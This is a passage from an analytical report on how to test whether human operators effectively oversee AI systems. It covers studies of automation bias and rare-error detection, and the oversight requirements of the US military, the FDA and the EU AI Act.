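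Even if participants are told nothing about the planted errors, they still know they are in a test, so conditions are not normal. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy only if, among other things, the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. He warns of a laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

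A buyer can recover some of the missing information by running two sessions. The first contains many planted errors and measures *d′*. The second uses the AI's natural error rate and counts only how often people override correct outputs, which are plentiful. If B's rate of needless overrides falls from 10% in the first session to 2% in the second, and B's sensitivity has stayed at 2.12, then B catches about 53% of errors in the second session instead of 80%. A few hundred cases are enough to detect such a fall in needless overrides. If sensitivity falls too, as it presumably does when a driver's mind wanders, the true figure is lower than 53%.

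Bad results from a test with planted errors are easier to interpret than good ones. If an operator misses 10 of 20 planted errors, the assessor can rule out a miss rate below 30% under those conditions with 95% confidence. Errors are rarer and shifts longer in real work, which is unlikely to make the operator more watchful, so 20 planted errors can be enough to reject an oversight arrangement. Catching all of 59 planted errors supports the 5% bound on the miss rate only for operators who encounter errors as often as the test presented them.

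## Controlled experiments on people who oversee AI

The formula for the best criterion predicts that operators will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Experimenters can test this by varying only how often errors occur. The relevant experiments cover people who search images without AI, people who supervise an automated system, and people who use an AI tool.

### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one. When only one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30% and decided much faster that no tool was there. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. At this lowest rate, each of the twelve observers searched 2,000 images but had only about 20 tools to find.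 When the same laboratory used realistic X-ray images of luggage in 2007, observers missed 46% of the rare targets.

Some of these misses may come from hasty key presses, since observers in another experiment caught their mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners also miss rare targets.

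Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare (in 1–30% of images) and when about half of the images contained one. Differences were measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When targets were rare, observers leaned much more towards answering "absent" (*g* = 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not reliably change (*g* = 0.13, −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data for the analysis.

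These results support testing operators in two sessions, one with planted errors and one without. That method assumes sensitivity stays the same when errors become rare, which seems true on average. It may not be true of a particular task, since Caruso and colleagues expect future studies to find changes in sensitivity between −0.66 and 0.92.

Observers shifted further towards answering "absent" when the experimenter told them after every image whether they were right. In experiments on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the shift appeared only with such feedback. Doctors and drivers seldom learn immediately about an error they let through, so a test that gives immediate feedback may exaggerate how reluctant operators will be to override the system in real use.

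A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a smartphone game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% when the target was one of 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A single detection rate for all errors could hide a difference this large, so assessors need to list the rates for the most dangerous kinds separately.

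Planting errors also changes what people look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. In one block, they added 50 images, either all or half of which contained a T, and told the students after each added image whether it had contained one. The students then found more of the Ts in the original images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment, with two possible target letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added images.

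Planting large, obvious bleeds could therefore teach the hospital's doctors to look for that kind. Their result would then overstate how many bleeds they will find once the planting stops, and would show little about how well they find subtle ones. Airports in many countries avoid part of this problem by projecting fictitious weapons into luggage images during normal work as well as in training.

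### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The observers in these experiments did the searching themselves, whereas the driver of the supervised car watches a machine that does the work well nearly all the time.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people detect failures in automation whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting failures if the reliability had been constant. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently in both conditions. Many scenario tests alternate between stretches of good and bad performance, which may keep operators more alert than steady good performance would.

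The automation in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly. Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested whether people notice a failure that happens only once in a 30-minute session. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one plus other tasks. In both the simple and the multiple-task conditions, more participants noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. Participants who had only the complex monitoring task noticed it equally well in both periods.

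A buyer would therefore learn little from a ten-minute demonstration drive about drivers who also have to follow a route and answer a dispatcher. The assessor needs to give drivers their usual other duties and let the car run without trouble until late in the drive, then introduce the failure. The assessor can test each driver on a first failure only once, because afterwards they know that the car can fail. To show that drivers miss fewer than 5% of first failures, a buyer would need to test 59 drivers, and all of them would have to notice the failure.

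### Advice that is sometimes wrong

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly recognised. As the boxes became more accurate, participants worked faster and made fewer mistakes overall, but they also more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. When the AI performed badly, participants who recognised this found more of the letters it had missed, while those who overestimated its accuracy did much worse.

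The order in which people see an image and the AI's advice also affects how many errors they make. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays). Participants who searched each image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers than participants who saw both together, and they raised no more false alarms. RAIR and RSR require an answer before the AI's advice appears, so a test built on them may overstate how many errors doctors will catch in a hospital that shows the image and the advice together.

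What participants learn about the tool can have a similar effect. According to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who knew about the drawbacks of such software depended on it less but still benefited from it. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a written message beside the mammogram and found that changing the message affected how well people detected cancer. An assessor therefore has to record the briefing and the wording of the advice along with the result. If the supplier later rewrites the messages, the old result may no longer apply.

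Experienced doctors resist wrong advice better than beginners, but many still follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
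|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulation, with 223 health professionals, that included this baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below what they achieved alone. A buyer needs the condition without advice to tell whether operators merely fail to catch the tool's errors or make mistakes they would have avoided without it.

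### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 370 measured effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. There were also gains when people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI alone outperformed people.

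Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and *synergy*, in which person and AI together outperform either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured synergy, so their results don't show that human oversight usually fails. Operator B, whose overrides lowered accuracy from 90% to 89%, doesn't achieve synergy but is still a useful safeguard if a missed bleed does much more harm than a needless examination. A buyer should therefore decide which kind of oversight the system needs before choosing how to measure it.

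Later results with language models are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so physicians apparently gained little from a tool that outperformed them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, as well as work suggesting larger benefits when physicians receive training in AI.

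Training does not necessarily help physicians recognise bad advice. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

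The average covers all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three with unaltered advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Some of this difference comes from losing the good advice that the comparison group had, and the rest comes from following bad advice. Either way, the result shows that a training certificate cannot replace testing the trained physicians with faulty advice. Half of the cases contained an error, far more than a hospital would accept, so these physicians had more reason to be suspicious than they would have at work.

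### Unfair grades and discriminatory advice

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people treat a machine's errors differently from a colleague's. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. The exercise deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair grade.

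In the harsh version, the teachers' own grades were still wrong by an average of 1.39 points when the label named a colleague and 1.59 when it named an AI. Using a regression, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%, though the simple averages differ by only 0.20. In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference, so an assessor who planted only lenient grades would have missed the effect.

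The teachers rated the AI as less able and less fair than the colleague, but were still more likely to leave its harsh grade uncorrected. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. A school that tests a grading tool on enthusiastic volunteers may therefore find more deference than it would among the rest of its staff. If it asks only about attitudes, it may not detect the deference.

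Discriminatory advice is harder to recognise than a wrong grade. Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied such advice in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Their 1,400 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany and made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. One version of the AI discriminated, and another was programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though participants' own biases still influenced the decisions.

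In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a failure of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and better information about the AI would not fix it. The participants also needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

A recruiter may not be able to detect discrimination from a single recommendation. There may be an ordinary reason why the AI rejected one qualified woman, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many similar men and women. Counting how many individual errors participants catch would therefore be an unsuitable test. The assessor should give participants matched applications that differ only in gender, and compare the final decisions by group. Gaube and colleagues likewise suggest that overseers monitor fairness across many decisions. A bank could assign this monitoring to someone who sees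 all its decisions.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

The advice in these experiments was a single answer that a person could accept or reject. A computer-use agent, an AI that operates a web browser and other software, may take dozens of steps to produce its answer, and any step may contain an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

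In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for young visitors and had estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none got the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

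The aquarium task also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an error. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. For the next two studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used questions with definite answers. Answers to such questions can be scored, but the questions leave out cases in which the agent has misunderstood what its user wants. An assessor who includes those cases has to agree with the user beforehand on which assumptions the agent may make.

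The second study compared three summaries of an agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

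For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the existing one. Each participant judged four finished answers with each interface, two right and two wrong, and had about five minutes per answer. The checklist marked each requirement with a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross according to the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

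The overall accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply the following counts:

| Result | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence after recognising a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

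Participants caught no more errors with the new interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that they no longer rejected. They recognised wrong answers faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, and became more confident. Confidence increased most when they accepted a wrong answer (*g* = 0.85), although the confidence interval is wide (0.01 to 1.88). With the new interface, participants were on average more confident when they missed an error than when they found one.

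A buyer who judged the interfaces by speed, confidence or overall accuracy would have chosen the new one but gained no protection against the agent's errors. Both interfaces would fail a requirement that operators miss fewer than 5% of errors. Although twelve participants are far too few to rule out a modest improvement, a miss rate near 5% is implausible under these conditions, given 11 misses in 24.

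Five minutes is also long compared with some plans for human oversight. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An acceptance test therefore has to allow the same time per case as the employer will.

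### Volunteers and professionals

Results from volunteers searching for letters may not apply to radiologists, because participants in experiments often have no relevant training, stay for an hour, and harm nobody if they make a mistake. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* acknowledges that its participants, who were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, may have treated missed illnesses and false alarms alike, which physicians do not. Stakes can also affect how often people miss targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivated people miss fewer rare targets.

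The objection about training is weaker, because experiments with screeners, radiologists, physicians, teachers and bank employees found similar failures. Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion. Short sessions are more likely to hide failures than to cause them, because monitoring can deteriorate within half an hour. Low stakes remain a serious limitation. A radiologist who knows that a patient's life depends on the answer may look longer than one who rates images for a study, and none of these experiments can show how much difference that makes.

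Some evidence from real care is more encouraging. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a language model's assessments. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians would have noticed a dangerous error. Researchers cannot ethically plant such errors in the care of real patients, so they need simulated cases to test this.

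Experiments can also separate causes that normally occur together. If teachers in a school left an AI's harsh grades unchanged, they might be trusting the AI, agreeing with the grades or saving time. Goulas and colleagues could attribute part of the remaining error to the label because they randomly assigned which teachers saw it.

As with planted errors, a bad result is easier to generalise than a good one. The people who reviewed the agent's answers had experience with such systems, could search the web themselves, and had no other work to do. In half of their right-or-wrong judgements the answer was wrong, so the prevalence effect should hardly have affected them. If a company's staff approved the same agent's work between other duties, and errors were much rarer, the company would need a specific reason to expect them to miss a smaller share of errors than these reviewers did.

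## Official requirements and operator trials before use

Buyers seldom have to devise their own acceptance test, because public authorities already require some of the evidence. In the US military, soldiers try a new weapon in exercises and senior officials judge the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, expects manufacturers to watch a small group of people use their device. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible, but does not specify how they should show that it works.

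### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version. It sets guidelines to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. An unintended engagement is an attack on someone or something that the commander and operator did not mean to attack, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

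The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the term "meaningful human control". Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and its interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. These requirements cover people, weapon and setting together, but the directive sets no thresholds for meeting them. For example, it does not specify whether a weapon passes if one crew member in ten misreads the display.

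Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* explains that senior officials review an autonomous weapon before development and deployment, unless it is exempt, in addition to the testing that every weapon undergoes. The final decision therefore depends on their judgement of the evidence, which may be the only workable arrangement as long as nobody can say how much human judgement is "appropriate".

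The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. In June, a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to issue a new version within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. With yearly reviews, the requirements could change while a weapon is still in testing.

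### Developmental and operational testing

The US military distinguishes developmental from operational testing. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether components, and then the whole system, meet the technical specification and the contract. In *operational testing*, typical military users try the system under realistic conditions. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), developmental testing in the Air Force focuses on the safety of flight, and operational testing on tactics and operating concepts. A warning display could pass a developmental test because it shows every alarm within half a second, then fail an operational test because crews under attack ignore most of the alarms.

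Evidence about trust and control should therefore come mainly from operational testing, which happens late, when design changes are expensive. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) argue in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testing has focused on the technical product's performance and reliability and neglected how its integration with operators may affect performance.

Two guidebooks from 2025 recommend involving users in developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends putting systems in front of operational users early and often. It also warns that current methods depend on predicting performance from a small number of test points, which testers cannot do for AI-enabled systems. A model trained on unrepresentative data may look effective if the test data are unrepresentative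 in the same way, as with the classifier that detected snow instead of wolves.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically and independently. It excludes decision aids, so it would apply to a self-driving supply truck but not to software that only recommends a route. The department notes that when no operator is in continuous control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. One of them would then have to satisfy the tracing condition. The department acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often subjective, inconsistent or untestable, and that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems "are not yet comprehensive or mature".

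### Thirteen concepts for testing people and AI together

The most detailed official list of what to test comes from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Its framework for human-systems integration (how well people and a system work together) contains 13 concepts, which the guidebook on AI-enabled systems summarises with a recommendation for each. The office groups them by the stages of a military model of decision-making:

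- *observe and orient*: mental models, knowledge of the system's limits, awareness of the situation, explainable AI, and three aspects of information quality (objectivity, utility and interpretability);
- *decide*: trust and reliance, emergence, and workload;
- *act*: the division of functions between people and system, usability, and the quality of training.

The office recommends measuring trust across operating conditions and evaluating its calibration against the system's performance. Assessors need this because it tests resolution as well as average trust. But the guidebook defines trust as properly calibrated when a person's *reliance* matches the system's performance. Suppose the supply truck drives badly in dust and standing orders forbid using its automation there. Soldiers who obey will rely on the truck correctly even if they believe it can cope with dust. Their mistaken belief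 will show when an emergency leads someone to ignore the order, so testers need to record belief and behaviour separately.

Calibration also needs a reliable figure for the system's own performance in each condition. If the truck handles about 80% of situations in dust correctly, pinning that figure down to within five percentage points takes

*n* ≈ 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

independent situations in dust alone. Rain and darkness each need their own trials, and an update to the model may make all of the figures obsolete. The department makes the same complaint in general terms: AI-enabled systems need more test resources than conventional ones because their behaviour changes often, and many programmes lack the time, money or staff.

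Testing what people know about the system's limits is easier, because no one has to wait for a rare failure on the road. The office recommends assessing this knowledge and whether users' mental models let them predict what the system will do. Testers could show soldiers recordings of 40 situations, ask which ones the truck would handle, and compare the answers with what it did. Correct answers in a classroom don't guarantee that a soldier will notice when the truck reaches a limit during a long night drive, but a soldier who cannot answer has little chance of noticing.

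The recommendation for workload is to measure both normal and abnormal levels, within safety constraints. Testers should also check that people can understand the information they receive during realistic spikes. The safety constraints may keep acceptance tests from covering the moments when oversight is most likely to fail. For example, a test director can't put soldiers in the danger of a real ambush to recreate its confusion. Simulation might fill some of the gap, but the department considers current simulations not yet ready for testing AI-enabled systems under mission conditions.

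*Emergence* means behaviour that arises from the interaction of people and systems and that none of them shows alone. For example, two automated trucks might each wait for the other at a narrow bridge until a driver learns to get them moving by covering a sensor. A scenario test would include this only if someone had anticipated it. The office therefore recommends paying for *free play*, in which participants act without a script, and following up any unexpected behaviour. Free play is a good way to discover problems, but it is poor at ruling them out, and because every run is different, it gives no clear failure rate to compare with a requirement.

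The office insists on representative users when it assesses the quality of training, which excludes engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews. An expert crew may know every weakness of the truck from months of development, while an ordinary crew has had only a short course. If the expert crew catches all the planted failures, that is evidence only about how experts perform.

The office notes that there are no "off-the-shelf" measurements for emergence or explainable AI, and it sees a need for new survey scales for several other concepts. Situational awareness has better measures than self-report, but the office advises against promising to use them without adequate resources. That is sensible budgeting, but it allows a test plan to omit direct evidence of whether operators know what is going on. The framework is most useful to a buyer as a list of what to look for, but it doesn't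 set acceptable levels of trust, workload or knowledge of limits.

### The Army's attempt to measure soldiers' trust

In 2023, the Department of Defense established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop better measures. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University published the Center's guidebook in 2025, for people who develop and test autonomous weapons that use machine learning. It deals with operators' trust as well as the reliability of the system. An Army laboratory collected data for the Center from 114 soldiers at six events, which Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe:

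| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Played through two attacks without robots, then with those expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Simulation | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Tried new systems in mock battles over three weeks; 11 used an armed drone |
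| Engineering event | 23 | Took part in platoon exercises with a four-legged robot and AI planning software |
| Live-fire event | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from a drone; 6 practised with an armed robot |

Most of the soldiers were infantry, so the samples were far more representative than students would have been. In the force-on-force exercise, researchers asked about trust before and after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions, which can show whether trust changes with experience. They also spent a month with the soldiers and filmed them planning missions, using the systems and discussing what had gone wrong. For the simulation, the researchers used terrain and errors from earlier exercises. They asked the soldiers about their trust and also measured their reliance and performance.

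Existing trust questionnaires were mostly developed with civilians or with young service members who had little field experience. Mezzacappa and colleagues therefore wrote a new one with help from experts at the West Point military academy. It asked soldiers to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" in tasks where mistakes can be fatal, such as covering a flank and avoiding fire on friendly troops.

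The questionnaire did not work well. Mezzacappa and colleagues examined what it measured using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Three of the four factors made sense: whether the device follows the plan and functions, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust whose answers moved in the opposite direction from the rest. The researchers concluded that this version may not measure trust clearly, and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis covered 67 participants across three events, a small number for this method even if some answered more than once.

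The live-fire event shows how hard it is to control such a trial. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups meant to experience different levels of success, to test whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. Soldiers who saw a drone break had good reason to trust it less. But the supplier will presumably fix the fault before delivery, and a trust score from the broken prototype would then be for a different product from the one delivered.

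Mezzacappa and colleagues were still collecting and analysing data when they published. They don't report how well trust matched performance or compare trust with how soldiers later used the systems in service. The study shows that researchers can collect trust data in demanding exercises, but a buyer can't yet tell from it whether high or low scores predict anything.

No international treaty prescribes a test of human control over autonomous weapons. In November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on a two-year process to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified the convention can block a stricter text,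 according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. Guiding principles that the members adopted in 2019 call for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment, but they don't prescribe a test of human control either.

Such a test would become important if campaigners succeed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Enforcing the ban would require deciding which weapons it covers, and a government is unlikely to give up a weapon over a criterion that nobody can check.

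### Fifteen users of a medical device

The FDA has a more settled procedure, described in its guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). *Human-factors validation* tests whether the intended users can operate the final design without serious errors. It concentrates on *critical tasks*, which are tasks that could seriously harm the patient or the user, including by compromising medical care, if done wrongly or not done. For the hospital's scan-reading tool, these might include matching a result to the right patient and noticing that the tool failed to analyse a scan.

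The manufacturer first analyses the risks to identify these tasks, then designs scenarios that cover all of them. The participants must resemble the people who will use the device, and the manufacturer's own employees normally do not qualify. They receive the same kind of training as real users, and some time should pass before the test so that they can forget some of it. They then use the device in a realistic simulation without help. The FDA does not accept sessions in which participants think aloud, since people don't normally do that at work.

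Observers record errors, close calls and difficulties, and afterwards ask participants what happened. The manufacturer has to trace each problem to its cause and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk. There is no fixed pass rate. If one doctor opens the wrong patient's result because two buttons look alike, that can be enough reason to change the buttons, even if the other participants had no trouble.

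In general, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants, and at least 15 from each group if a device has distinct groups of users, such as radiologists and emergency doctors. In support, it cites a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, *Beyond the five-user assumption*. She drew random groups from 60 people who had tested a piece of software. Groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and no group found less than 90%. Her result concerns how many problems a group finds in an interface, which differs from how often users make a mistake. For mistakes of a given frequency, the formula used earlier for missed errors gives the chance of seeing at least one:

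| Users who make the mistake | Chance of seeing it with 15 people | Chance of seeing it with 59 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 45% |

A test with 15 people will usually reveal a confusing button that misleads one user in five, but probably not a mistake that one user in a hundred makes. If all 15 perform a critical task correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. The FDA's method is meant to find and fix design flaws. The small sample becomes a problem if a hospital takes a successful validation as proof that doctors will almost always catch the tool's errors.

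Showing the 15 doctors more errors would lower the upper bound on the miss rate, but not to the 5% that the buyer requires. With the correlation within operators assumed earlier, the bound would still be about 5.8% even if the doctors saw an unlimited number of errors and caught every one.

The choice of critical tasks also affects the result. If a manufacturer lists "read the tool's result" but not "recognise a wrong result", participants can complete every task and still agree with the tool when it misses a bleed. For software that marks suspicious areas on images, the FDA also has guidance on reader studies, which compare how accurately doctors interpret images with and without the software. A hospital should ask for those results and for the number of wrong outputs that doctors corrected, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy.

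### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to many more settings, including hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

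Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For example, the provider of the scan-reading tool could build in an override and tell hospitals to allow at least two minutes per scan. When the provider assesses the tool before sale, the override exists, but the two-minute minimum is only an instruction to a hospital that may not have bought the tool yet. The provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists.

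The central provision lists what the overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's limits, detect its anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias. This wording permits a system whose users could intervene but seldom do. However, the same article requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and a regulator could reasonably argue that oversight fails this requirement if it never catches an error.

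For remote biometric identification, the law bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If each person recognises 80% of false matches, together they stop 96% when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% when they miss the same ones. An assessor therefore has to test pairs of people on the same false matches, because individual scores do not show how much their mistakes overlap.

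An amending law postponed these duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

Providers also need standards that turn Article 14 into requirements an auditor can check. If the EU recognises a European standard, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. In 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on a Trustworthiness Framework, and the international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was a committee draft. The Commission gave the delay in the European standards as a main reason for postponing the duties.

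### Checklists or trials

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum expect auditors' methods to range from simple checklists to trials in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and have to detect errors, intervene and override wrong decisions. An auditor testing the scan-reading tool would look for different evidence under each approach. The checklist items on training, automation bias and the stop button follow the paper's examples.

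| What Article 14 must enable | A checklist item | A trial |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding limits and detecting anomalies | The doctor has received adequate training | Doctors predict which scans the tool will misread, then search for planted errors |
| Awareness of automation bias | Someone has told the doctor about it | Doctors judge the same kinds of scans with wrong advice and without advice |
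| Correct interpretation | The manual explains every output | Doctors explain what a borderline result means for the patient |
| Overriding the output | The software has an override and hospital policy permits its use | Doctors override wrong results, and leave correct ones, at normal working speed |
| Stopping the system safely | There is a stop button | Staff stop the tool during a shift and find every scan it has not finished |

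A hospital could satisfy every item in the middle column by providing a lecture, a manual and two buttons. The item on automation bias is the least informative because people who doubt an AI may still leave its mistakes uncorrected, as the Greek teachers did.

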